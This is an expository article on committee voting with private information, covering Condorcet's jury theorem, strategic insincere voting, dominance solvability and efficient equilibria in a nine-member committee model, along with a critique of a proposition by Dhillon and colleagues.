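# Committee voting without delegation: dominance solvability, multiple equilibria and abstention

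## A committee with partisans, an expert and partly informed voters

Committee voting with private information is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. A group must choose between two options, one of which is right given the facts, but the facts are uncertain and each member has a different piece of evidence about them. Game theorists study whether a majority vote combines this evidence, and how members should vote when they consider what the others may know.

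The problem is harder when members differ in what they want as well as in what they know. Imagine a company board voting on whether to buy a competitor. Three directors want the purchase whatever the competitor is worth, and one opposes it on any terms. A fifth has seen the competitor's books. The other four have heard only rumours and would happily let the fifth decide, but directors cannot delegate their votes, and the committed supporters outnumber the committed opponent by two. The four have no obvious best choice, and the game has several equilibria, some much better than others.

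In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) analysed committees of this kind, mainly to compare them with committees whose members can delegate. Their version without delegation, which they call direct democracy, has the following rules.

### The rules of the game

The committee chooses between option A and option B. An unknown fact, the state, is either a or b. The right option is A in state a and B in state b. All members share the same prior probability of state a. They vote simultaneously, voting costs nothing, and each may vote A, vote B or abstain. The option with more votes wins, and a fair coin decides a tie.

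A partisan wants the same option in both states. An A-partisan gets a payoff of 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and a B-partisan gets the reverse. An independent gets 1 if the outcome matches the state and 0 if it does not. Before the vote, each independent receives a private signal, a or b. The expert's signal matches the state with probability 1, so she knows the state. A non-expert's signal matches it with probability q, which is strictly between one half and 1. Given the state, one member's signal carries no information about another's.

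The members know who the partisans are, who the expert is and how reliable the non-experts are. Only the signals are private. This assumption suits a small standing committee better than a general election, where voters cannot know these things about one another. Dhillon and colleagues treat the case of private types separately.

A pure strategy fixes one action for each signal and leaves nothing to chance. With two signals and three actions, a non-expert has nine pure strategies. One is sincere voting, where the non-expert votes for the option their signal favours. Three ignore the signal by always voting A, always voting B or always abstaining. The other five respond to the signal in other ways, such as voting B after signal b and abstaining after signal a.

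A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each member, such that no member can raise her own expected payoff by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. She calculates that payoff from the prior, her signal and the others' strategies. An independent's expected payoff is the probability that the committee chooses correctly, so all independents are trying to maximise the same number. They may still fall short of the maximum, because equilibrium rules out only improvements that one member can make alone, and two or three members could sometimes do better by changing their strategies together. Dhillon and colleagues narrow the set of equilibria somewhat by keeping only those in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

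Much of the analysis depends on when a voter is pivotal, meaning that her choice changes the outcome, including by making or breaking a tie. Suppose A leads by L votes among the other members. If L is 0, her vote decides the outcome. If L is 1, a vote for B produces a tie and therefore a coin toss, and if L is −1, a vote for A does the same. At every other value of L her vote makes no difference, so she can ignore those cases when deciding how to vote.

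An A-partisan who votes A gains whenever he is pivotal and loses nothing when he is not. The same is true of a B-partisan who votes B and of an expert who votes for the option she knows to be right. This settles how most of the committee will vote, leaving only the non-experts' choice to work out.

### Counting the votes

Since partisans and experts vote predictably, a short sum describes every possible result. Let z be the partisans' lead for A, that is, the number of A-partisans minus the number of B-partisans. Let k be the number of experts, u the number of non-experts, and m the non-experts' net vote for A (their votes for A minus their votes for B). Experts add k to A's lead in state a and take k away from it in state b. So:

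- in state a, A's lead is z + k + m;
- in state b, A's lead is z − k + m.

The non-experts control only m. If they all ignore their signals, m is the same in both states. If some respond to their signals, m varies by chance, and under sincere voting it tends to be higher in state a.

Dhillon and colleagues illustrate their argument with a committee of nine: three A-partisans, one B-partisan, one expert and four non-experts. This is the board described above, with z = 2, k = 1 and u = 4. A's lead is 3 + m in state a and 1 + m in state b. A therefore wins in state a if m is above −3, and B wins in state b only if m is below −1. A coin toss decides the outcome if m is −3 in state a or −1 in state b.

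If the non-experts' votes cancel out, so that m is 0, A wins by three votes in state a and by one vote in state b, and the expert's knowledge doesn't affect the outcome. For it to matter, the non-experts' net vote has to go against the partisans, but not by too much. Only m = −2 gives the right outcome in both states.

Dhillon and colleagues leave the prior and the value of q open in this example. This section assumes that both states are equally likely and, where a number is needed, that q is 0.6, which means a non-expert is right six times out of ten.

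### Condorcet's theorem and the assumption of sincerity

The oldest result on the subject gives a reason to think that four such people should just vote as they see it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern statement of his theorem with two premises: each member votes correctly with the same probability, which is greater than one half, and one member's being correct is independent of another's. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1, just as more tosses of a slightly biased coin are more likely to show its bias. If each member is right with probability q = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648 in a group of three, 0.733 in a group of nine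 and about 0.98 in a group of 101.

Partisans do not fit these premises. When the states are equally likely, an A-partisan votes for the right option exactly half the time, and all three are always right or wrong together.

Condorcet also assumes that members vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this does not follow from members all wanting the right decision. In their model, everyone prefers the better option, but sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium.

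The reason is that a member's vote affects the outcome only if the others have split evenly, so she should vote as if she knew that they had. When the others vote sincerely, an even split reveals something about their signals, and this information can outweigh her own signal. Laslier and Weibull (2006) reconstruct this argument in *Commitee decisions* for a committee that has no partisans and does not allow abstention.

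Suppose a member sees signal a with probability 0.8 in state a, and signal b with probability 0.7 in state b, the precisions in an example by Laslier and Weibull. In a committee of nine, a member is pivotal when the other eight have seen four signals of each kind. This split is about three times as likely in state b, where signals are more mixed. Her own signal a favours state a by 0.8 to 0.3, which is less than three to one. State b is therefore slightly more probable, and she should vote B although her signal points to A. In a committee of seven, she is pivotal when the others split three to three, which is weaker evidence for state b, so she should still follow her signal. Laslier and Weibull prove that whenever the two precisions differ, sincere voting is not an equilibrium under simple majority rule once the committee is large enough.

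When the precisions are equal, the argument fails because four signals for a and four for b cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration overlooks this. In it, a juror who believes the defendant is guilty imagines her eight colleagues split four to four, and concludes that innocence must be more likely than she had thought because four competent people believe in it. But four equally competent people believe in guilt, so with symmetric signals the split gives her no reason to change her mind, and her own signal breaks the tie. *Condorcet’s Jury Theorem without Symmetry* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) sets out this benchmark, with equally likely states, equally precise signals and no partisans, and shows that sincere voting is an equilibrium in it.

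In the committee of nine, the states are equally likely and the non-experts' signals are equally precise. If sincere voting fails there, the cause can't be unequal prior probabilities or differences in precision among the non-experts' signals.

### Sincere voting in the nine-member committee

Let all four non-experts vote sincerely with q = 0.6. Nine votes are cast, so there are no ties. The table gives every case.

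| Non-experts who see signal a | m | Probability in state a | A's lead in state a | Probability in state b | A's lead in state b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.1296 | 7 | 0.0256 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3456 | 5 | 0.1536 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3456 | 3 | 0.3456 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.1536 | 1 | 0.3456 | −1 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.0256 | −1 | 0.1296 | −3 |

In state a the committee is wrong only if all four non-experts see the wrong signal, so it is right with probability 0.974. In state b it is right only if at least three of the four see the right signal, which has probability 0.475. Overall the committee is right with probability 0.725. That is better than one non-expert deciding alone, but slightly worse than Condorcet's majority of nine people with q = 0.6, even though this committee has a member who knows the answer and none of the nine do.

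Suppose one non-expert has seen signal a and the other three non-experts vote sincerely. Without her vote, A's lead is 3 plus those three voters' net vote for A in state a, and 1 plus their net vote for A in state b. She is pivotal when this lead is zero.

In state a, that requires all three colleagues to have seen the wrong signal, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. In state b, it requires two of them to have seen signal b and one signal a, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.432. Given her own signal a, the probability of state a is 0.6 and that of state b is 0.4. The probability that the state is a and her vote decides is therefore 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.038, and the probability that the state is b and her vote decides is 0.4 × 0.432 = 0.173.

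So she should vote B, which helps the committee in the cases that make up the 0.173 and hurts it in those that make up the 0.038. Abstaining would leave all these cases to the coin, which is better than voting A but worse than voting B. The case for B is even stronger after signal b, so her best plan is to vote B whichever signal she receives. If she alone switches to that plan, the committee's probability of being right rises from 0.725 to 0.792, even though her vote no longer uses her own information.

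This result holds for any q above one half. For a non-expert with signal a, the second weight is 3q/(1 − q) times the first, which is more than 3 for all such q. The ratio is 4.5 at q = 0.6 and 27 at q = 0.9. More reliable colleagues make the insincere vote more clearly right, because all three are less likely to be mistaken in state a. Less is at stake, however, because one vote seldom decides the outcome when the non-experts are reliable.

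The expert does not cause the failure either. Without the four partisans, the expert and the four non-experts form a committee of five. If the others vote sincerely, a non-expert is pivotal with probability 0.288 in both state a and state b. Being pivotal carries no information about the state, so she should follow her signal, and sincere voting is an equilibrium.

Sincere voting is not an equilibrium here because A leads among the partisans. They cast three votes for A and one for B, so A needs only two of the five independents' votes to win and B needs four. The independents therefore vote under a rule tilted heavily towards A. Austen-Smith and Banks proved, for members with identical preferences, beliefs and precision, that sincere voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule is the best one for a committee that votes sincerely. When both states are equally likely, the evidence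 does not justify a tilt towards A. The tilt would be appropriate if state a were much more likely from the outset. With q = 0.6, following one's signal becomes an equilibrium in the nine-member committee when the prior probability of state a is between about 0.82 and 0.91.

A unanimity rule is the extreme case of such a tilt. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains that a pivotal juror under this rule has to suppose that every other juror has voted to convict, which can outweigh her own signal. The non-expert in the committee of nine faces a similar situation in state a, because her vote matters only if all three of her colleagues have got it wrong.

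People may not reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that voters may be unable or unwilling to do the calculation, and that they may care about voting honestly for its own sake. Laslier and Weibull show that even a slight preference for sincerity makes sincere voting an equilibrium once the committee is large enough, because each member is so rarely pivotal that the preference outweighs her expected effect on the decision. With nine members, a slight preference is not enough. A non-expert with signal a who votes sincerely lowers the probability of a right decision by 0.134, so she would have to value sincerity more than an eighth as much as getting the decision right.

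*On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) cites a large field experiment in which people substantially overestimated the chance of a close result. Misjudging her influence in this way need not change the non-expert's choice, which depends on the ratio of 0.173 to 0.038. If she overestimates both by the same factor, she still votes B.

Her reasoning depends on the assumption that the other three non-experts vote sincerely. If all four reason as she does and vote B regardless of their signals, m is −4 and B wins by one vote in state a and by three in state b, so the committee is right only half the time. A non-expert who expects the other three to vote B should vote A, whatever her signal. A then wins by one vote in state a, and B wins by one in state b.

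## Why eliminating dominated strategies does not settle the vote

Each non-expert's best choice depends on what she expects the other three to do, and they face the same problem. One way to resolve this is to start by ruling out strategies that are a bad idea whatever the others do. If every member can do this, each has fewer possibilities to consider, and some of her remaining strategies may turn out to be bad ideas too. Sometimes repeating the process leaves only one possible result, and the members can then work out how the vote will go without guessing at one another's expectations. In the nine-member committee, the process settles only what the partisans and the expert will do.

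### Elimination in rounds

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Strict dominance requires it to do better in every case. That is of little use in voting, because all of a member's strategies give her the same payoff whenever the other members' votes decide the result regardless of hers.

Iterated elimination first deletes weakly dominated strategies from every member's list. Each later round does the same, checking dominance only against the strategies the other members have left. The process ends when no more strategies can be deleted. A game is dominance solvable if a single outcome is then left. Members may still have several strategies each, provided that nobody's payoff depends on which of them they use. In the committee, an outcome consists of A's chances of winning in state a and in state b.

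*Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance* (Østerdal, 2003) cites a proof by Christian Ewerhart that two rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies solve any finite game like chess, where two opponents see every move and the result is a win, a loss or a draw.

In voting theory, the idea goes back to Robin Farquharson, who in 1969 called the procedure "sophisticated voting" and called a voting game "determinate" if it led to a unique outcome. In *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (1979), Moulin proposed dominance solvability as a weaker substitute for strategy-proofness, which requires that no voter can ever gain by misrepresenting her preferences. Many familiar procedures are dominance solvable, including voting by veto and a series of votes between two alternatives.

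Plurality voting is often not dominance-solvable. *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?* (Dhillon and Lockwood, working paper 1999, journal version 2004) studies elections in which everyone knows everyone's preferences and the option with the most votes wins. With three options and more than three voters, the first round of elimination removes only the strategy of voting for one's worst option. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on which option is worst, that option can no longer win, so a vote for it is wasted even for those who like it. The next round removes those votes and leaves a contest between two options, which is always solvable. When the agreement falls clearly short of two thirds, elimination stops after the first round.

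Suppose two of six voters rank the options x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. Each option is worst for only a third of the voters, and each can win in an equilibrium where nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. This case is not unusual. Dhillon and Lockwood calculate that if every voter's ranking is drawn at random, their sufficient condition for solvability holds with probability 0.123 for nine voters and 0.003 for twenty.

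A similar pattern appears under approval voting, where a voter may support as many options as she likes. According to *Dominance solvable approval voting games*, the game is dominance solvable if at most two candidates can win after voters drop their weakly dominated strategies, but it is not solvable if every candidate can still win.

The committee has only two options, so one round of elimination would be enough if each voter knew which one she preferred. Voting for that option would weakly dominate voting for the other or abstaining. Dhillon and Lockwood could leave abstention out of their model because the first round would always remove it. But a non-expert on the committee doesn't know which option she prefers, and her vote may be needed to correct the result in one state while doing harm in the other. Abstaining can then be better than voting either way.

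### Why the order of elimination can matter

The procedure above deletes all weakly dominated strategies at once in each round. Deleting them one at a time can give a different answer, as in the following game. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Ann plays down | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

For Ann, up weakly dominates down. The two are equally good if Bob plays left, and up is better if he plays right. For Bob, left weakly dominates right, because they are equally good if Ann plays up and left is better if she plays down. If down and right are deleted together, one outcome remains, in which both players get 1. If only right is deleted, Ann is indifferent between up and down, so neither can be deleted and Bob may get 1 or 5. If only down is deleted, Bob is indifferent between left and right, and Ann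 may get 1 or 3. The game is therefore solvable only when down and right are deleted together.

Down was inferior only because Bob might play right, so once right is deleted, there is no longer a reason to reject down. Hillas and Samet (2014) identify this as a general problem with iterated weak dominance, since a strategy deleted early may no longer be weakly dominated given what the players know at the end. Strict dominance avoids the problem because a strategy that is worse in every case is still worse after some cases are deleted. In finite games, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted makes no difference, as Apt (2004) explains in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*.

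*Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) shows that there is a class of games in which the order of elimination does not matter for weak dominance either. In these games, whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others are doing, all the other players are indifferent too. Any two complete eliminations then leave the same game, apart from duplicate strategies and the names of strategies. Ann and Bob's game violates this condition because, when Bob plays left, Ann gets 1 either way, while Bob gets 1 or 5 depending on her choice.

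Dhillon and colleagues cite Swinkels and Marx's *Corrigendum* (2001) to that article and state that the order of elimination does not matter in their voting game because voters have strict preferences between the options. This is right for almost every prior but wrong when the two states are equally likely. Suppose that in the committee of nine the expert abstains and three of the four non-experts have a net vote of −2. This cancels the partisans' lead of 2, so the fourth non-expert decides the result in both states. If she always votes for the same option, that option always wins. She is right half the time whether she chooses A or B, so she is indifferent between them, but the partisans are not.

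Such coincidences occur only at particular priors. The difference between a member's payoffs from two strategies is the average of the differences in state a and in state b, weighted by the prior. Unless both differences are zero, this average is zero at no more than one prior. The game has finitely many pure strategies, so only finitely many priors violate the condition. One half, the natural prior to assume, is one of them. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a direct argument shows that the order of elimination makes no difference for the committee of nine.

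### The committee of nine

After the first round of elimination, each partisan can only vote for his own side, and the expert can only vote for the option she knows is right. Each non-expert loses the three of his nine strategies that respond to the signal the wrong way round: voting B after signal a and A after signal b, voting B after signal a and abstaining after signal b, and abstaining after signal a and voting A after signal b.

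Each of these strategies is weakly dominated by its mirror image, which uses the same two actions but swaps which signal leads to which. Since the signal is right more often than not, the swap moves votes towards A in state a and towards B in state b. It never lowers the committee's chance of being right, and it raises that chance whenever the voter can change the result. Dhillon and colleagues also conclude that these strategies are weakly dominated, but their proof compares each one with two strategies that ignore the signal. Which of those two is better depends on how the others vote, so neither dominates the original strategy by itself.

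Six strategies remain for each non-expert: always voting A, always voting B, always abstaining, voting sincerely, and two half-sincere strategies in which she votes with her signal after one signal and abstains after the other. None can be eliminated. To show this for the three that ignore the signal, we need only consider cases where the other three non-experts also ignore theirs. The last three columns of the table give the committee's probability of being right for each action the fourth non-expert might take.

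| Net vote for A of the other three | A's lead without her, state a | A's lead without her, state b | She votes A | She abstains | She votes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first row is the case from the end of the previous section, in which the other three all vote B, so the fourth should vote A. If two vote B and one abstains, the expert already decides the result, and any vote from the fourth would risk a tie in one of the states. If one votes B and two abstain, there is a tie in state b, and the committee needs one more vote for B.

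In each row, only one action makes the committee right with certainty, so her signal cannot help her do better. If she took a different action after one of the signals, the committee would sometimes be wrong, because either signal can occur in either state. Her only best reply in each row is therefore to take the certain action after both signals. This is true for any q below 1 and any prior that gives both states some chance, although the probabilities in the table assume equally likely states.

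The three strategies that respond to the signal also survive when the states are equally likely. Suppose two of the others always vote B and the third votes sincerely. The fourth non-expert is pivotal exactly when the third has received the wrong signal, which has probability 1 − q in both states. She therefore learns nothing about the state from being pivotal, and her only best reply is to vote sincerely. If the third instead abstains after signal a and votes B after signal b, her only best reply is to vote A after a and abstain after b. If the third votes A after a and abstains after b, her only best reply is to abstain after a and vote B after b.

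A strategy that is the only best reply to something the others might do cannot be weakly dominated, even by a random mixture of other strategies. Each of the six is the only best reply to some combination of surviving strategies. Suppose a procedure that deletes strategies, in any order, is about to delete one of the six from a non-expert's list for the first time. The non-experts' strategies in the combination that supports it are still available, because none of the six has yet been deleted from any non-expert's list. The partisans' and the expert's strategies are available too, since no alternative is ever better for them. The strategy is therefore still the only best reply to an available combination, so the procedure cannot delete it.

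Any order of elimination eventually removes the strategies that the first round removed, because the strategies that dominate them always remain available and are still strictly better in some surviving case. Every complete elimination therefore leaves the same set of strategies. The four non-experts began with 6,561 combinations of pure strategies, and 1,296 are left. These include all four voting A, which makes A win in both states, and all four voting B, which makes B win in both, so the game is not dominance solvable.

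### The general result and its missing condition

The same argument works for larger committees. Label the options so that z, the partisans' lead for A, is zero or more, and suppose there is at least one expert. Take one non-expert and let M be the other non-experts' net vote for A. Without her vote, A's lead is z + k + M in state a and z − k + M in state b.

If M is −(z + k), A's lead is 0 in state a and −2k in state b. If she votes for A, A wins in state a, and B still wins in state b because −2k + 1 is negative. Abstaining or voting for B would give up some or all of the chance of being right in state a, so always voting for A is her only best reply.

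If the net vote M is k − z, A's lead is 2k in state a and 0 in state b. Her vote for B then breaks the tie in state b, while A still wins in state a, so always voting B is her only best reply. When k − z is negative, as in the committee of nine, the others produce this net vote by voting B rather than A.

These combinations may require some members to abstain, so abstention must also survive elimination. With one expert, abstaining is the only best reply when M is −z, because A is then ahead by one vote in state a and behind by one in state b. With more experts, abstaining is a best reply both when M is 1 − (z + k), where a vote for B would create a tie in state a, and when M is k − z − 1, where a vote for A would create a tie in state b. No other strategy is a best reply in both cases, so none can dominate abstention.

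This argument requires enough non-experts to produce these net votes. The largest is z + k votes for B, which must come from the other non-experts, so u must be at least k + z + 1. In that case, always voting A, always voting B and always abstaining survive every order of elimination. The game is therefore not dominance solvable, because A wins in both states if all the non-experts vote A, and B wins in both if they all vote B.

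Dhillon and colleagues state this result as the first part of their Proposition 6 and prove it using the same two net votes. In the proof, they write that u is at least k + z + 1 "by assumption", but the proposition does not contain that assumption. It requires that there is at least one expert, that the number of independents is at least the partisans' lead, and that the experts and the larger group of partisans together make up no more than half the committee. If the larger partisan group has n members and the smaller has n − z, the last requirement is that k + n is at most half of 2n − z + k + u. This simplifies to u being at least k + z, which is one less than the proof requires.

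The smallest committee that satisfies the stated assumptions, one expert and one non-expert with no partisans, is a counterexample. The first round of elimination leaves the expert voting for the right option. If the non-expert abstains, the committee is always right. If she votes, she either agrees with the expert and changes nothing, or disagrees and produces a tie. After the first round, abstaining therefore dominates all her other strategies, so the game is solved in two rounds with the right outcome in both states.

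More generally, suppose u is exactly k + z. Even if all the other non-experts vote B, A still leads by one vote in state a, so one more vote for A can never correct a mistake there. It may do harm in state b, and abstaining therefore dominates it. What happens next depends on whether the experts outnumber the partisans' lead:

- If k is greater than z, B is ahead in state b as soon as nobody among the non-experts votes A. Votes for B are then useless as well, and elimination leaves only abstention. The experts decide, and the game is solvable.
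- If k is no greater than z, the non-experts may still need to vote B to overcome the partisans in state b. Voting B and abstaining both survive, and the game is not solvable.

So the first part of Proposition 6 is true except when u equals k + z and k is greater than z. The general proof requires u to be at least k + z + 1, and in the committee of nine both are 4. With one fewer non-expert, the general proof would no longer apply, but the committee would still be unsolvable because it has only one expert (k = 1) and a partisan lead of two (z = 2).

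A misprint probably explains the gap. The second part of the proposition, which concerns equilibria, assumes that the number of independents minus the number of experts is at least the number of independents plus z + 1. No committee can satisfy this, because the left side is smaller than the number of independents and the right side is larger. If the second mention of independents should read "experts", the inequality becomes u ≥ k + z + 1. Dhillon and colleagues state the same condition in their proposition on voting with delegation, where they find that the game is solvable.

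### Prediction without dominance solvability

If the committee's game were solvable, members who trusted one another to reason through the rounds of elimination could predict the vote. They would also need some faith in the procedure itself. Dhillon and colleagues cite work by Uday Rajan that justifies iterated elimination from common knowledge, meaning everyone knows the relevant facts, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Hillas and Samet argue that the usual procedure does not capture common knowledge of this kind of rationality, because early deletions may later lose their justification.

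Solvability would also help to predict what members learn from experience. In *Adaptive Learning and Iterated Weak Dominance*, Marx (1999) showed that when a certain type of learning process settles down, players end up playing combinations equivalent to those that survive iterated nice weak dominance. Weak dominance is "nice" if, whenever a player is indifferent between the dominating and dominated strategies, everyone else is too. In some games the result also holds for ordinary weak dominance. Such a result would predict where learning leads in a solvable game, but it hardly narrows the prediction for a committee with 1,296 surviving combinations.

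In the committee of nine, eliminating dominated strategies guarantees that the committee is right at least half the time when the states are equally likely, because every surviving strategy makes A at least as likely to win in state a as in state b. It does little to determine whether, or by how much, the committee does better than that. In one surviving combination, two non-experts vote B and two abstain, which gives the right result in both states.

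Dhillon and colleagues nevertheless write that inefficient outcomes are "likely" without delegation (the quotation marks are theirs). The failure of dominance solvability alone does not support this claim. It shows that eliminating dominated strategies does not select an outcome, but not how often members would reach a good one by other means. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, neither keeping left nor keeping right is a dominant choice, but most drivers pass safely because they follow a convention. The members of a standing committee might likewise agree beforehand on who will abstain. Whether they manage this is a question about behaviour, and the difficulty of coordinating, which Dhillon and colleagues also stress, is a better reason for pessimism than unsolvability.

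Solvability also does not guarantee a good outcome. Dhillon and Lockwood give an example with three voters and three options. The first voter ranks the options x, z, y, the second z, x, y and the third y, z, x. Option z would beat either of the others in a two-way vote. But the first and third voters would rather have a random draw among all three options than their middle option, z, so elimination leaves them only a vote for their favourite. The second voter can then be sure of one vote for x and one for y, and does better by voting for x than by voting for z, which would create a three-way tie. The game is dominance solvable, and x wins although two of the three voters prefer z to x.

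## Efficient equilibria in which similar voters act differently

The committee of nine gets the right outcome in both states whenever two non-experts vote B and the other two abstain. Counting votes gives the general condition for this and the number of ways a committee can meet it.

### Cancelling the partisans' lead

A's lead is z + k + m in state a and z − k + m in state b. For the right option to win in both states, the first number must be positive and the second negative. So z + m must be above −k and below k, or in one line:

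|z + m| < k.

The sum z + m is A's lead before the experts vote. The k experts can overcome a lead of up to k − 1 votes for either option. If the lead is exactly k, there is a tie in one of the states, and if it is larger, the experts make no difference.

With one expert, z + m must be exactly 0. Each additional expert adds two values of z + m that work. The table shows what happens if experts join the committee of nine while the partisans (z = 2) and the four non-experts stay the same. If the non-experts ignore their signals, they have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of votes and abstentions.

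| Experts | Values of m that work | Combinations that work, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | −3, −2, −1 | 30 |
| 3 | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | 50 |

With three experts, m can be 0, so all the non-experts can abstain. Dhillon and colleagues point out that this is an efficient equilibrium whenever the number of experts exceeds the partisans' lead.

Some committees cannot meet the condition. The non-experts can reduce A's lead by at most u votes, so u must be at least z − k + 1, which means that the independents must outnumber the partisans' lead. In Dhillon and colleagues' efficient equilibria, z non-experts vote B and the rest abstain. This requires u to be at least z, but fewer non-experts are enough when there are several experts.

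When the independents outnumber the larger partisan group's lead over the smaller one, the right option is also the one most members want. In the committee of nine, eight members want A in state a and six want B in state b.

### The ten efficient equilibria

With one expert and four non-experts, m must be −2. Either two non-experts vote B and two abstain, which allows six arrangements, or three vote B and one votes A, which allows four. The lone vote for A is useful even though A is already ahead among the partisans, because if that member abstained, m would be −3 and the vote would be tied in state a.

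In all ten arrangements, A wins by one vote in state a and B wins by one vote in state b, so a non-expert who departs from her role causes a tie or a wrong result in one of the states.

Following a signal doesn't help either. If a non-expert who was supposed to abstain votes sincerely instead, she adds a vote to the option that was going to win anyway when her signal is right, and causes a tie when it is wrong. With q = 0.6, the committee is then right with probability 0.8. The smallest loss comes from departing from the plan by one vote after only one of the signals, for example by voting B after signal b and abstaining after signal a. This still lowers the probability to 0.9.

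A margin of one vote makes the partisans and the expert pivotal too. A partisan who abstained would turn a win for his side into a tie. All ten arrangements are therefore strict equilibria, meaning that any member who changed strategy alone would be worse off.

No other behaviour by the non-experts is efficient. If one of them responded to her signal or chose at random, m would vary, and only one value of m is efficient. The non-experts must therefore ignore their signals, which does not harm the committee because the expert already knows the state.

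With a second expert, one non-expert could vote sincerely if the other non-experts exactly cancelled the partisans' lead. The right option would still always win, and her signal would affect only the margin.

The four non-experts have the same preferences and are equally well informed, but they cannot all do the same thing, because there are more of them than the committee needs to cancel the partisans' lead. m is 4 if they all vote A, 0 if they all abstain and −4 if they all vote B. In general, non-experts have to take different roles when z is at least k and u is at least z + k. If the committee had only two non-experts, both could vote B.

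### McLennan's theorem

These calculations rely on an expert who is certain of the state. A more general argument shows that a committee whose members share a goal always has a good equilibrium, even if nobody is certain. This is a property of common-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff, and McLennan (1998) applied it to voting in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*.

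Suppose that every member's expected payoff is W, the probability that the committee decides correctly. There are finitely many combinations of pure strategies, so at least one of them gives the highest W. Choosing at random cannot improve on it, since the result would only be an average over pure strategies. If one member could raise her own payoff by departing from this best combination, she would also raise W, which is impossible because W is already at its highest. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium.

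It follows that the best equilibrium is at least as good as anything the members could do, including voting sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks had shown that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium, which seemed to undermine Condorcet's theorem. McLennan showed that the theorem's conclusions still hold, because if sincere voting gives a large group a high probability of being right, some equilibrium gives it a probability at least as high. If sincere voting is not an equilibrium, some member can raise W by departing from it, so the best equilibrium is strictly better.

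Dhillon and colleagues extend the argument to committees with partisans, which are not common-interest games. They first fix each partisan's vote for his own side, which is a best reply whatever the others do. The independents then play a game in which they all have the same payoff, so the combination of strategies that is best for them is an equilibrium of that game. It is also an equilibrium of the full game, because the partisans have no reason to change their votes. No independent needs to use a weakly dominated strategy, because replacing it with one that dominates it never lowers W.

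They use a similar device when members do not know who the partisans are. They imagine a second game in which members who turn out to be partisans have the same payoff as independents, but A-partisans can only vote A and B-partisans can only vote B. Everyone in this second game has the same goal, so the theorem applies. The second game's equilibria correspond one to one with the undominated equilibria of the original game, because partisans vote the same way in both.

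This extension works only because partisans' votes do not depend on anything they might learn. If members instead wanted different amounts of evidence before supporting A, they would have neither a common payoff nor a fixed vote, and a combination that was best for one member might give another a reason to deviate. In *On the Possibility of Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2017) use McLennan's result for voters with the same preferences and note that they cannot apply it when preferences differ.

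McLennan also showed that when the voters are in symmetric positions, the good equilibrium can be a symmetric one. If one voter could gain by switching from the best strategy that all of them could share to another strategy, the group would gain if every voter switched with the same very small probability, because two voters would hardly ever switch at once. The shared strategy would then not have been the best. But the best symmetric equilibrium may be worse than the best equilibrium overall. It is worse in the committee of nine, because no strategy that all four non-experts share makes m equal to −2 every time.

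Barelli and colleagues conclude that when voters have common preferences, elections fail to combine information because no feasible strategies would do so, not because voters draw perverse inferences in equilibrium. That is true of the best equilibrium, but a committee may end up in a worse one. The theorem explains why nobody would want to depart from the best combination of strategies once everyone expected it, but not how they would come to expect it.

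### Who votes and who abstains

In one efficient equilibrium, two of the four non-experts, Carla and Deniz, vote B while the other two, Emil and Farah, abstain. In another, the pairs swap roles. Dhillon and colleagues stress that any reassignment of roles among the non-experts gives another equilibrium, so nothing in the description of the game favors one assignment over another.

All ten arrangements give the four members the same payoff, so none of them minds which arrangement they use or which role they take. But each has to know which arrangement the others have in mind. If Carla and Deniz act on the first plan while Emil and Farah act on the second, all four vote B, and B wins in both states. If the pairs swap plans, all four abstain, and A wins in both states. In either case, the committee is right only half the time, even though every member has followed an efficient plan.

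Increasing the number of non-experts from four to eight, with everyone else unchanged, raises the number of efficient arrangements to 784. These are about 12% of the combinations in which the non-experts ignore their signals, the same share as in the committee of nine.

A standing committee could use seniority to decide which non-experts vote and which abstain. Suppose the two longest-serving non-experts always vote B and the others abstain. Everyone can work out their own role without discussion, and because the equilibrium is strict, nobody who expects the others to comply has a reason to deviate.

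Voters also don't have to be sure that the others will comply. Suppose Emil is supposed to abstain but thinks that Deniz may forget to vote. If Deniz forgets, Emil should vote B in his place. If Deniz votes as planned, Emil's vote would cause a tie in state a. When the states are equally likely, abstaining in the first case is as harmful as voting in the second, so Emil should abstain as long as he thinks Deniz is more likely than not to vote.

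Fixed roles fail if the membership changes. If one A-partisan misses a meeting, z falls to 1, and two votes for B produce a tie in state a. A better convention is for the z most senior non-experts to vote B, whatever z is that day. This requires everyone to know who the partisans are, as the model assumes. Some non-experts must also vote for an option regardless of what they have heard about it, which they might find hard to explain outside the committee.

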